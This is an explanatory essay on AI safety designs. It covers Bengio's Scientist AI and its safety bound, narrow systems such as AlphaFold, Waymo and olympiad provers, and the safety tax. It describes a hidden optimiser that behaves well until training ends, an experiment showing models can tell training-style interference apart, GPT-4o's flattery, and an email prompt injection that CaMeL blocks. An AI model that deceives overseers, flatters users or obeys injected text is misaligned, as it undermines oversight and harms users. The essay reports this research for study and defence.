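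Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a marker that moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The chance of a step to the right equals the chance the Predictor publishes, as long as that is between a quarter and three quarters. Any forecast in that range is therefore correct, so a Predictor could use its forecasts to steer the marker. To steer it to +5, the Predictor would have to push right from every position below 5, including zero. But because the line is symmetrical about zero, a consequence-invariant Predictor has to push equally hard in opposite directions at mirror-image positions. Zero is its own mirror image, so the Predictor can't push there at all.

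It could still steer the marker to zero, which is its own mirror image. The paper acknowledges this gap, and also that the condition is difficult to verify by observing a system's behaviour. It suggests, though, that developers could write a training objective that satisfies the condition by definition.

### The safety bound

Training could produce a dangerous Predictor by accident, even if it never rewards steering. The paper's main theorem gives an upper bound on the probability of this at every step of training.

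A Predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind its guardrail would raise the log-odds of the harmful event by more than a chosen amount, compared with a system that never answered anything. The proof sorts all possible Predictors into bands, so that those in the same band are about equally far from the posterior, as measured by the training objective. It then shows that

P(training produces a dangerous Predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

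Before training, when the networks' settings are random, some fraction of the Predictors in each band is dangerous. R_shell is the largest of these fractions. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the dangerous fraction within any band.

Suppose that, in the worst band, one Predictor in a billion is dangerous before training, and training makes dangerous ones at most a thousand times more common. The chance of ending up with a dangerous one is then at most one in a million. If one in 10,000 is dangerous before training and training can make them 10,000 times more common, the upper bound is 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing.

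The proof takes only a few lines, because if the dangerous fraction stays below some limit in every band, it stays below that limit overall. The hard part is showing that the two factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that both are, but acknowledge that neither can be computed directly in practice, and nobody has measured either.

Their argument about R_shell is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, a Predictor acts as the guardrail for a mental-health chatbot. For the chatbot to severely harm a hundred healthy users, the guardrail might have to misjudge a hundred crucial messages to each of them, or ten thousand in all. If one Predictor in a hundred made any given error, and the errors were independent, one in 10 to the power of 20,000 would make all of them.

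This number is only meant to give a sense of scale, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. A neural network's errors are often far from independent. A Predictor that had learned to treat warm, agreeable messages as harmless might misjudge all ten thousand for that one reason. According to an appendix, dangerous Predictors could be much more common than the simple picture suggests if the training objective barely penalises the harmful errors.

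The argument about C_bad relies on consequence-invariance. If nothing in training measures consequences, training can favour dangerous Predictors only through an accidental link between danger and something training responds to. Researchers could look for such a link by comparing equally accurate Predictors and checking whether the training signals correlate with danger. They could also search a band for dangerous Predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, though finding none would not prove it.

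The proposal includes a weaker result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. With enough computing power, the Predictor approaches the posterior, and the system becomes as safe as one whose guardrail uses the posterior itself. The result doesn't involve C_bad, but it applies only in the limit, not to the imperfect Predictors people would actually use.

It also assumes that the ideal guardrail is good enough over a whole series of answers, but checking each answer separately does not ensure this. With a threshold of 0.1, the guardrail would release a hundred answers that each raised the log-odds by 0.09. If those increases added up, the total would be 9, enough to turn a risk of one in a million into about 0.8 per cent. The paper says that developers would need something like a budget for the total risk, and leaves its design to future work.

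### What the argument leaves out

The theorem covers only the danger that the Predictor itself ends up acting as if it had a harmful goal. It does not cover misuse, for instance by someone who gets around the guardrail and asks for a poison.

The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes. If the data predate the discovery of a drug's rare side effect, the Predictor would give the drug a low probability of harm. The exact posterior would too, and the theorem defines safety by what the data support, which may differ from what is true.

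The theorem also does not cover agents that people build on top of the Predictor, or groups of Predictors that interact. A company that used one Predictor to assess compounds and another to supervise its laboratory agents could apply the theorem to each Predictor, but not to the whole arrangement. This omission is awkward because the Predictor might first be used as a guardrail, which would make it part of an agentic system.

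Someone also has to define the harmful event. According to the paper, a definition that could withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human aims. The proposal needs a less robust definition, because only the guardrail uses it and training doesn't optimize against it.

LawZero (2026), the Montreal non-profit where Bengio directs the research, announced the paper with the claim that "there is no trade-off between accuracy and safety". This makes sense within the paper's argument, because a Predictor that gets closer to the posterior becomes both more accurate and less able to mislead the guardrail. But a very accurate system that, for safety, withholds some answers and takes no actions could still be much less useful than an agent.

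### Objections and replies

Publishing a prediction can make it come true. Suppose the chemist's investors ask how likely her drug is to be on sale by 2035. If the published figure is high, they will pay for the trials, and the real probability will be 80 per cent. If it is low, they will pull out, and the probability will be 10 per cent. The system would be right to publish either 80 or 10 per cent, so accuracy doesn't determine which figure it gives. A system with hidden preferences could choose the figure that leads to the outcome it prefers.

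In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking for the probability in an imagined world where someone deletes the answer before anyone reads it. This removes the Predictor's freedom to choose among self-consistent figures, but the investors get a forecast that assumes nobody reads it. Under the 2026 design, the Predictor estimates what would follow from publishing each figure, and the software around it chooses among the self-consistent ones by a written rule, such as preferring the one with the lower predicted harm. Somebody still has to decide whether the investors hear 80 or 10, but people can now audit the rule behind that decision. Fornasiere and colleagues describe accurately predicting the effects of publishing a figure as an open problem.

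Training might also produce a hidden optimiser, a network that internally pursues a goal that nothing in training rewarded. Such a network might answer accurately almost all the time but falsely when it mattered. The 2025 paper points out that a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits to describe the agenda, which lowers its prior probability. This gives some protection against such theories, but the hidden optimiser would be in the network that approximates them.

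The 2026 paper answers this more directly. It argues that false answers, whatever their cause, must form a coordinated pattern to do serious harm, and that the bound covers all such patterns. This answer is therefore as strong as the claims about R_shell and C_bad. A hidden goal is the clearest case in which errors would not be independent, because it would coordinate them, so the answer holds only if networks with such goals are rare among accurate ones.

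The Predictor might also contain information about a danger that it cannot express in its answers. Researchers call the task of extracting such information "eliciting latent knowledge". Bengio and colleagues reply that their system has to state its hidden causes in ordinary language, that the Predictor has to give each of them a probability, and that training penalises explanations whose probabilities are inconsistent. A user can also ask whether a claim is true, rather than what a person would say about it. They concede that this is only a partial solution, because some of what the network represents may not correspond to any sentence. In their view, the safety theorem doesn't need a full solution, since hidden knowledge would again have to produce coordinated errors before it could do serious harm.

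Users could still turn the Predictor into an agent by questioning it repeatedly. Fornasiere and colleagues think two restrictions on a public version might be enough to prevent this misuse. Users could ask only about facts, and could not ask how agents would behave. A second copy of the system would help filter out forbidden or harmful questions.

The restrictions would stop someone from asking what an expert would do to make LSD. Taken literally, they would also stop the chemist from asking how many patients will forget to take her drug. They apply only to the public version, and anyone who stole the network could remove them, which is one reason the 2025 paper calls for security measures and laws as well as guardrails.

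The forum post *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* revives Armstrong's argument about tools. It argues that if someone asked how to cure cancer, the system's answer could include building an agent to do it. The 2026 Predictor doesn't write plans, but the Explainer or a user could suggest one, and the statement "an agent with this budget would find a cure" might deserve a high probability. In that case, the only protection would be the guardrail and the reader's judgment.

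The post's objection about science is more serious. Observation alone often can't show what causes what. People who take a drug may have worse livers because the drug damages the liver, or because doctors prescribe it to patients who are already ill. An experimenter can find out which by giving the drug to patients chosen at random, but the Predictor never runs experiments. One reader replied that causes generally come before their effects, and that people are usually right when they describe causes. The author answered that a system relying on this would only be indexing human knowledge.

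The Predictor's training data would include the results of experiments that people have already run, so it could learn from randomised trials without conducting any. It would still need a way to choose the next experiment, and Bengio and colleagues argue that its predictions can provide one.

The chemist's earlier search for a lethal dose between 0 and 100 milligrams shows how this could work. At the start, the Predictor should give a probability of 50 per cent that 50 milligrams kills the cells and 99 per cent that 99 milligrams does. Testing 99 milligrams would yield only 0.08 bits of information on average, because the result is almost certain, while testing 50 milligrams would yield a full bit. A short program can reproduce the seven-step search by picking the most informative dose, adding the result to the conditions of the next question, and repeating. It is much less clear that this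 method would work for a project in which the researcher has to invent an instrument or change the question halfway through.

Scientist AI gives up exploration, but Bengio's group hopes it will need less data. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, although playing well takes a large network. If theories about the world are similarly compact, a modest amount of real data could identify them, and simulated examples could then train the Predictor. But programmers already know the rules of Go, and Bengio's group acknowledges in the 2025 paper that this approach has generally been less successful when a system has to learn the rules itself. Researchers had tried the proposed methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than frontier models.

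The post's author also predicts that Bengio's team will always be behind laboratories that let their systems explore. Bengio and colleagues reply that software around the Predictor can search databases, run simulations and execute code for it, under rules that people can inspect. But they don't design a full agent of this kind. They also warn that training the Predictor itself through interaction and feedback on the results would bring back the pressure they want to remove. Companies train their agents in much this way, so the Predictor can't use one of its competitors' main methods.

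As a guardrail, the Predictor would not have to compete with agents, because a company could keep its agent and have the Predictor check what it does. But a guardrail has to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. If the critics are right that a system without agency will fall behind at understanding the world, the Predictor will not be capable enough to do this.

A company could also leave the guardrail out to save money or time. Bengio and colleagues think only global coordination can solve this, and they hope governments will agree on limits more easily once a safer system can deliver many of the same benefits. Their answer is more definite than Karnofsky's about reckless competitors, but it depends on the safer system working.

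### How far LawZero has got

LawZero began at Mila, the research institute that Bengio founded in Montreal. The acknowledgements in the 2026 paper list many supporters, including the Gates Foundation, Schmidt Futures, the Future of Life Institute, Coefficient Giving, Canadian research bodies and the British agency ARIA, but give no amounts. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chip maker Nvidia had donated computing resources for training and evaluating core components of Scientist AI at scale. LawZero didn't specify how much computing power Nvidia donated.

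In late November 2026, LawZero's *Research* page listed the 2025 paper, the non-technical overview and one experiment, but no trained Scientist AI and no large-scale result.

The experiment used existing language models from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families, with 8 to 32 billion parameters. While a model processed one sentence of a text, the researchers either switched off some of its internal activity or added random noise to it. They then asked the model which sentence they had disturbed. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy, and could also learn from labelled examples to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

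This matters for safety because developers have long switched off parts of a network during training, whereas they sometimes add noise when it is in use. A model that can distinguish the two might detect that it is being trained, and a hidden optimiser could use that to behave well until training ended. The result is relevant to one of the dangers that Scientist AI is meant to avoid, but it doesn't test the design.

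Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scale. The 2026 paper suggests some of these tests. Researchers could fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data to get early evidence, although the finished Predictor would not start from one. They could then give the model pairs of statements that differ only in form, such as "the drug is harmless to the liver" and "the manufacturer stated that the drug is harmless to the liver", and check that it assigns the two different probabilities when the manufacturer is wrong.

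## Narrow systems at work: proteins, driverless taxis, mathematics and toxic molecules

Scientist AI is still mostly a design, but people have used narrow systems for years and have carefully measured how well some of them work. The results vary considerably by field. Protein structure prediction still relies mainly on a narrow system, while in mathematics general models have caught up with specialized ones.

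### AlphaFold and the work around it

A protein's shape largely determines what it does, but finding one shape by experiment can take months or years. By 2021, biologists had found the shapes of around 100,000 proteins this way, out of billions whose sequences they knew.

AlphaFold, the structure predictor among the chemist's four systems, comes from DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how it works. The software first searches databases for similar proteins in other organisms. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so positions that change together across these proteins are probably neighbours. One part of the network estimates which positions are close and keeps the estimates consistent. For example, if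 A is near B and B is near C, A can't be far from C. Another part places the amino acids in space. The network then refines the result by taking it as input and repeating the process several times.

The output is a position for every atom except the hydrogens, and a score for each amino acid that estimates how reliable its position is.

DeepMind entered AlphaFold in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test in which teams predict protein structures that experimenters have found but not yet published. AlphaFold's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best entry. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide, so AlphaFold was typically off by less than the width of one atom. On 3,144 protein chains that biologists published later, its median error was 1.46 ångströms. Training took about eleven days on 128 processor cores, and predicting the structure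 of a medium-sized protein took about a minute on one graphics processor.

In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome*, Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) applied AlphaFold to nearly all human proteins. Decades of experiments had covered only 17 per cent of the amino acids in these proteins, while AlphaFold gave confident predictions for 58 per cent. DeepMind has since released predictions for many other species, and biologists also use AlphaFold to interpret their own X-ray and microscope data. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*, a review of research on smell and taste receptors.

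The 2021 system's accuracy fell substantially when the databases held fewer than about 30 related sequences, and it was much weaker on proteins that get their shape mainly from contact with other, different proteins. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind introduced in 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including possible drugs. No version predicts whether blocking a protein would make a patient better. A chemist still has to choose the protein, decide whether a doubtful region matters, and test whatever she makes.

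General models have taken over some of this surrounding work. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Swanson, Wu and colleagues had a general language model play several scientists and a critic, who met to discuss how to design nanobodies (small antibody fragments) against new variants of the coronavirus. A human researcher set the aim and occasionally commented. The agents chose three specialist programs, including a version of AlphaFold, and wrote code to use them in sequence. Laboratory staff then tested 92 of the designs, and two bound better to recent variants while still binding the original virus.

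Two out of 92 is a promising start for a design project, though nobody compared the agents with a similar team of human scientists. The experiment is more informative about the division of labour between general and narrow systems. The language model used an existing program to predict how proteins fold, because that program was better at it. This arrangement resembles Drexler's bounded services, with a general system doing the planning. We can't infer much about the safety of such an agent from the safety of AlphaFold by itself, because the predictor gives the agent another skill without restricting what else it can do.

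### A taxi that drives and does nothing else

A Waymo taxi is a narrow agent. The passenger gives it a destination, and the car decides when to turn, brake or overtake without anyone approving each move. Waymo, which has the same parent company as Google, had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by the end of June 2026. Waymo publishes its crash rates next to estimates for human drivers in the same cities:

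| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

The last row corresponds to about three serious crashes, where human drivers covering the same distance would have had about 58.

These are the company's own figures, but its researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. The latest that Waymo lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The Waymo crashes come from reports that American law requires every operator to file, and the human rates come from police records and official estimates of miles driven. Kusano and colleagues matched the two by vehicle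 type, road type and location.

Waymo's rates of crashes involving any injury, an airbag deployment or a suspected serious injury were all lower than those of human drivers, by statistically significant margins. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo had 96 per cent fewer injury crashes (95 per cent confidence interval 87 to 99) and 91 per cent fewer crashes with an airbag deployment (76 to 98). None of the eleven crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

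The human baseline is the weak point. Following a federal estimate, Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it raises the human injury rate to allow for this. Without the adjustment, the human rate in the table would be about 2.56 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82 to 74 per cent, which is still large. The baseline also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures do not show that the car is safer than a sober, attentive person. The cities have little snow, and the comparison leaves out motorways.

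Data on insurance claims and crash types are consistent with the crash rates. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a comparison of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88 per cent fewer claims for property damage and 92 per cent fewer for injury. The reductions were 86 and 90 per cent when the comparison was with human drivers in the newest cars. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids counting miles by comparing the mix of crash types. If driverless cars are especially good at intersections, intersection crashes should make up a smaller share of their crashes. The results are consistent with the mileage studies, although the mix of crash types can't show how often cars crash.

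### How California gave permission, and took it back

California allowed Waymo's driverless cars onto its roads in stages. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) licenses driverless cars, and its Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) separately licenses companies that carry passengers in them. According to the California DMV, Waymo could test with a safety driver from 2014 and without one from October 2018. At first, the cars without a safety driver could drive only in Mountain View and a few neighbouring towns, and Waymo (2018) promised to notify any new community and apply to the DMV before expanding the area.

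Permission to carry passengers came later, also in steps. Under the CPUC's *Autonomous Vehicle Passenger Service Programs*, a company in the pilot stage could carry people but couldn't charge them. In February 2022, the CPUC (2022) issued the first permits to charge fares with a safety driver in the car. Waymo then got permission to give free rides without a safety driver, and in August 2023 to charge for them. The Asian Journal's *WAYMO’S ROBOTAXIS GET GREEN LIGHT TO ROLL INTO SAN JOSE* reports that by 2025, when the CPUC extended the service to San Jose, Waymo had more than 1,500 cars in four cities and was giving over 250,000 rides a week.

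Each permit names the conditions in which the car may drive, such as an area, a maximum speed and kinds of weather. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. Under a draft rule from the California DMV (2025), most manufacturers would have to test for at least 50,000 miles throughout the intended domain before applying to deploy there.

San Francisco still thought the state was moving too fast. In its challenge to Waymo's 2023 permit, the city's transport agency, the SFMTA, complained that the CPUC had evidence of almost 600 incidents in which driverless cars interfered with traffic, but had neither investigated them nor set limits. Some of the cars had stopped unexpectedly and blocked public transport. This sort of harm hardly appears in injury statistics, because a car that stops in front of a tram may hurt nobody. The city wanted the companies to meet safety requirements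 first and expand in increments.

Waymo's competitor Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, gave the city a stronger case. IoT World Today's *Cruise Self-Driving Taxi Operations Suspended in California* describes how, on 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her too, then tried to pull over while she was under it. Pulling over is normally right after a collision, but here, according to the DMV, it increased the risk of further injury and may have caused it.

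Cruise met California DMV officials the next day and, according to the DMV's suspension order, did not disclose the pullover. On 24 October, the DMV immediately and indefinitely suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and for deployment (California DMV, *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension*, 2023). Cruise could still test with a safety driver. General Motors gave up on the robotaxi business at the end of 2024, and Cruise no longer appears in the DMV's October 2026 list of companies with safety-driver permits (California DMV, 2026).

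Cruise's car was about as autonomous as Waymo's and just as narrow, yet it injured someone, so narrowness alone doesn't make an agent safe. Narrowness did limit how far the failure could spread, since the car injured only one person at one junction and couldn't resist when officials withdrew the permits. The main weakness was missing information, because the DMV couldn't judge the accident properly until it knew what the car had done.

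A generalist agent would be difficult to license in the same way. An official can list the streets where a driverless taxi may drive and count injuries per million miles, but there is no obvious equivalent of that list or that injury rate for an agent that both writes software and negotiates contracts.

### Mathematics, where general models caught up

The International Mathematical Olympiad gives the world's best school students six problems, worth seven points each, in two sessions of four and a half hours. In July 2024, two specialised DeepMind systems together scored 28 points out of 42, a silver-medal score one point short of gold.

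One of them, AlphaProof, wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language in which software can check every step. DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million problems into Lean, then trained AlphaProof by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for proofs the checker accepted. The other system, AlphaGeometry 2, dealt only with geometry. AlphaProof solved two algebra problems and one in number theory, and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem in 19 seconds. Neither could solve the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things.

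The score slightly overstates the systems' ability. People had to translate the contest problems into formal language by hand, and some solutions took up to three days, far longer than any student gets.

A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35 points, enough for gold. It read the problems in English, wrote ordinary proofs and kept to the students' time limit, and the Olympiad's own coordinators marked its work. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental general reasoning model, but its work was marked by three former medallists whom the company had recruited. Both models solved five problems and failed on the sixth. The Gemini model was slightly specialised, because Google had given it additional training on mathematical solutions and some advice on how to approach Olympiad problems.

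Aristotle, a specialist system from the start-up Harmonic, matched the generalists' score in 2025, solving five of the six problems with proofs in Lean. But it relied on a language model to sketch arguments in ordinary mathematical prose before proving them formally, so it drew heavily on generalist methods.

The drawbacks of narrowness in 2024 were therefore mostly limited range and inconvenience. AlphaProof needed a person to translate each problem and could do nothing outside mathematics, while the gold-medal models came from the same line of development as the chat products that write letters and computer programs. That gives companies a strong reason to invest in general models.

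The specialist system's advantage was certainty. If Lean accepts a proof, nobody has to trust the system that wrote it, provided the formal statement expresses the original question. An expert has to check a proof written in English, and can take a long time to notice that a fluent one is wrong.

People can have much of both. In January 2026, users of OpenAI's general model GPT-5.2 obtained an argument for problem 728, one of the many open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Aristotle turned it into a proof that Lean accepted. General models have since gone well beyond that problem, but the arrangement is still good for safety because the checker is simple and narrow, and its result doesn't depend on how persuasive the proof sounds.

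Any explanation of why general models caught up in mathematics but not in protein structure is partly a guess. Mathematicians write their work in words and symbols, which language models learn from in huge quantities, and a computer can check many of the answers used in training. AlphaFold learned from measured positions of atoms, which ordinary text hardly contains. If these differences are the reason, narrow systems should last longest where the data are specialized and the output is easy to measure.

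The gold medals count against narrow systems but not against systems without agency, because the models only had to think and write.

### Toxic molecules

Drug-discovery software usually looks for molecules that will help patients and avoids those likely to poison them. While preparing a conference talk on how new technology could affect chemical and biological weapons, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues had their company's model look for poisonous molecules instead. Within hours, it had proposed thousands that it predicted to be dangerous (*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, 2022).

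The researchers made none of the molecules. A predicted toxin may be harmless or impossible to make, and someone who wanted to use one would still have to produce and spread it. Even so, the experiment alarmed the researchers, who had spent years using such models to improve health and had given little thought to misuse.

The model had no goals beyond scoring molecules, no information outside chemistry and no ability to act, so it posed about as little risk of escaping human control as any software. The danger came entirely from the person who chose its aim, and the model's narrowness did nothing to prevent that misuse. It may even have removed one possible safeguard. A chat model's broader training allows it to recognise some dangerous requests, and its developers can train it to refuse them, with mixed success. A program that processes only molecules has no information about who is using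 it or why, so protection has to come from outside it, for instance from rules on who may use the software and from suppliers who check what their customers order.

Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025), in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, want developers to test for such dangers before releasing a model trained on biological data. They would focus on abilities that could contribute to very large-scale harm, such as a pandemic, partly so that testing doesn't hinder useful research, which is far more common. Biologists have spent decades deciding which experiments need such scrutiny.

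Transformer's *AI doesn't need to be general to be dangerous* accepts that loss of control depends on general intelligence, but argues that biological weapons and large cyberattacks do not, because expertise in one dangerous field is enough. AI has so far improved unevenly, with superhuman results in some areas and poor ones in others. If that continues, the article concludes, the first society-wide disasters should come from systems that are superhuman in one dangerous area and mediocre everywhere else.

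The argument holds for specialist models like the one Urbina and colleagues used, but some of the other examples fit less well. Transformer also mentions GPT-4o's flattery, which may have played a part in several suicides, and AI's effect on translators' jobs. Those harms come largely from general chat models that happen to be strong in one respect, and replacing them with narrow systems might well reduce the harm from flattery. The article tends to conflate dangerous abilities with narrow systems.

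The risks of general and narrow systems can also combine. Specialist software requires a user who knows what to ask and how to interpret the answer, and in the coronavirus project a general model supplied part of that knowledge. Restricting generalist agents while leaving specialist tools open to everyone might hinder amateurs who want to make poisons, but it would not affect experts.

### A rule for choosing between them

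*Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, 2026), a preprint not yet peer-reviewed, proposes a rule of "technological parsimony" for the British police. Under this rule, the police should prefer a narrow tool to a general-purpose model if the narrow tool can deal with the problem and the data, methods and expertise to build it are available.

Their main reason is that building a narrow tool forces people to answer the questions its safety depends on. The developers of a program that estimates whether two photographs show the same person, for example, must decide beforehand what a correct answer is, collect examples and measure the errors. They can then compare error rates across ethnic groups and test which parts of a picture influenced the result. A police officer who receives a match knows what the software contributed and what she still has to decide.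 Because similar programs do the same task elsewhere, a fault that researchers find in one force's system is a warning to the others.

When a general model summarises a witness statement, many different summaries would be acceptable, and one that contains no false sentence can still mislead by leaving something out. Bias may appear in word choice, such as calling one person "aggressive" and another "distressed", and a table of error rates would not reveal it. The officer can ask the model to explain its summary, but the explanation is also generated text and may have little to do with how the model produced the summary.

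The usual remedy is to have a person check the output. Relins and Birks consider this incoherent for much of the work that police want to hand over to software. An officer can't tell that a summary has left out the important sentence unless she reads the statement, and then she might as well have written the summary herself. Proper supervision would therefore take up the time that the software saves.

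This is right about summaries but too broad as a general claim. Checking sometimes takes far less effort than doing the work, as when Lean checks a mathematical proof. If a model marked the source sentence for each statement in its summary, an officer could at least check quickly for invented content. Omissions would still be hard to find.

In their view, restricting general models to unimportant jobs doesn't solve the problem either, because a document can become important later. For example, a supervisor may read a routine incident summary when deciding whether a child needs protection.

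Relins and Birks acknowledge the poor record of some narrow tools that police and courts have used, including face recognition and programs that predict reoffending, but they argue that researchers could find and measure the tools' faults. Narrow tools are also slow and expensive to build, so there are few enough of them for regulators to keep up, whereas a new use for a general model requires only a prompt.

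Their proposal would also stop a supplier from putting a general model behind a screen with a single button marked "summarise" and selling it as a narrow tool. The classification depends on the model, not the interface, and one general model anywhere in a chain of programs makes the whole chain general-purpose. By that standard, the coronavirus project counts as general-purpose AI, however many specialist programs it used.

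Relins and Birks admit that the rule has a large gap. They expect that when an agency asks whether a narrow alternative would do, in many cases "the answer will be no", because the training data don't exist, the task is too new or development would cost too much. The agency should then record why it needs a general model, so that it doesn't adopt one merely for convenience.

Relins and Birks want police forces to pause operational use of general-purpose models, even where that use is justified in writing, until researchers have developed ways to evaluate the models for particular police tasks and have gathered enough results. They think this is achievable, but not if forces adopt the models first, because a force that has reorganised its work around them will find it hard to stop. In the meantime, an officer with no narrow tool to summarise a long witness statement would have to summarise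 it herself.

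## Experiments and releases that show what safety costs in usefulness

For a police officer who summarises a witness statement herself because no narrow tool can do it, the safety tax is the working time she spends. A safer system may also complete fewer tasks, refuse harmless requests, interrupt people for approval, or lack features that its developer has withheld. Measuring these drawbacks separately helps, because reducing one can increase another. An agent that asks permission before every purchase might complete as many tasks as one that never asks, but it would be little use to someone who didn't want to supervise it.

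### What safety training does to a model's other abilities

The older name for this loss of usefulness is the alignment tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) traces research on it to Askell and colleagues at Anthropic, who asked in 2021 whether a model made to behave well would be weaker than the raw model. They found that simple measures, such as starting each conversation with an example of a helpful assistant, did not weaken large models.

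The tax was easier to see in 2022, when OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, on people's rankings of its answers. The model got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation, though OpenAI recovered much of the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training. Even so, people preferred a small InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. In the same year, Anthropic found that training on human feedback lowered its small models' scores on many tests but slightly raised those of its large models.

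Reasoning models, which write out a long series of steps before answering, reopened the question. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) started with s1.1-32B, an open reasoning model, and trained it further on 1,000 examples of refusing harmful questions. They tried two sets of examples, SafeChain, which includes a long chain of reasoning before each answer, and DirectRefusal, which includes only one short, fixed thought before each refusal. They then tested the model on mathematics and science, and counted how many of 1,000 new harmful questions it answered harmfully.

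| Stage of training | Reasoning accuracy, average of three tests | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| After DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in a model's reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. By that definition, the safety tax on this model was 7.1 percentage points with SafeChain and 30.9 with DirectRefusal. DirectRefusal removed nearly all the harmful answers but left the model worse at reasoning than it had been before it was trained to reason.

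The loss in performance varied a great deal between models. With SafeChain, a DeepSeek model lost only one point on the science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7 to 42.1 per cent. A third model, LIMO32B, lost eight points and gave slightly more harmful answers than before. Some of the tests are also small. The mathematics competition has 30 problems, so s1.1-32B's fall from 40 to 13 per cent after DirectRefusal means it solved four problems instead of twelve.

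Huang and colleagues call the trade-off seemingly unavoidable when safety training follows reasoning training. This contradicts the SafeChain paper, which reported that training on its data could improve reasoning on some tests. The differences between the three models suggest that much of the loss in reasoning comes from the training method. Huang and colleagues suspect that the DeepSeek model lost so little because another DeepSeek model wrote the SafeChain examples, so the examples resembled its own reasoning.

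DirectRefusal may have done its damage partly by teaching the model to think briefly about everything. That is probably not the whole explanation, because *Mitigating Safety Tax* cites other work in which shorter reasoning in the safety examples gave a better trade-off. Other researchers have tried freezing the parameters that matter most for reasoning while they train the rest. *SAVeR²* first teaches the model to reason about safety, then selects examples of moderate difficulty and rewards results that software can check, to keep general ability intact. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that earlier remedies had reduced the tax but left a slight loss.

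### CaMeL, an agent that plans before it reads

A developer can restrict a model with the software around it instead of retraining it. This approach has been tested most carefully against prompt injection, in which an outsider puts text in an email or web page that an agent mistakes for its owner's instructions. Training a model to ignore such text doesn't guarantee that it always will. In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere introduced CaMeL, a design in which the model that makes the decisions never receives text that an outsider could have written.

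Suppose the chemist asks her agent to find the price in a supplier's latest email and order the compound if it costs less than £500. A planning model sees only her request and a description of the available tools. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts the price and places the order if the price is below £500. A second model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the price. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. If the email also contains an instruction to forward her research files, the agent doesn't forward them, because the program has no step for sending files and the email can't add one.

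*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term control-flow integrity to mean that outside text can affect which branch of a program runs but can't create a new branch. This doesn't guarantee that a supplier's price is true, so a dishonest supplier could get an order by quoting a false one.

CaMeL can protect the data itself by enforcing policies about who may receive it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains how such policies treat combined data. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one file, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then only Bob and Carol may receive a summary of both.

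CaMeL's protection depends on the user, the planning model and the tools being trustworthy. It protects the chemist from strangers who want to hijack her agent, but not from a planner that learned a bad goal in training, which is the danger that Bengio and colleagues worry about most. The usefulness lost with CaMeL therefore secures only one kind of safety, and perhaps not the most important kind.

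Researchers usually measure those costs with *AgentDojo* (2024), a benchmark of 97 ordinary tasks, such as counting the day's appointments or inviting a colleague to a chat channel. The agent has 70 tools, and researchers can plant hostile instructions in what it reads. The CaMeL paper reports that an agent using CaMeL completed 77 per cent of the tasks, against 84 per cent for an unprotected agent.

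A loss of seven points is modest, but others have found a larger one. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, tested an adapted version of CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded against it, but it completed only 29 of the 97 tasks that involved no attack, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. A competitor's adaptation may not show CaMeL at its best, though other tests also found large losses.

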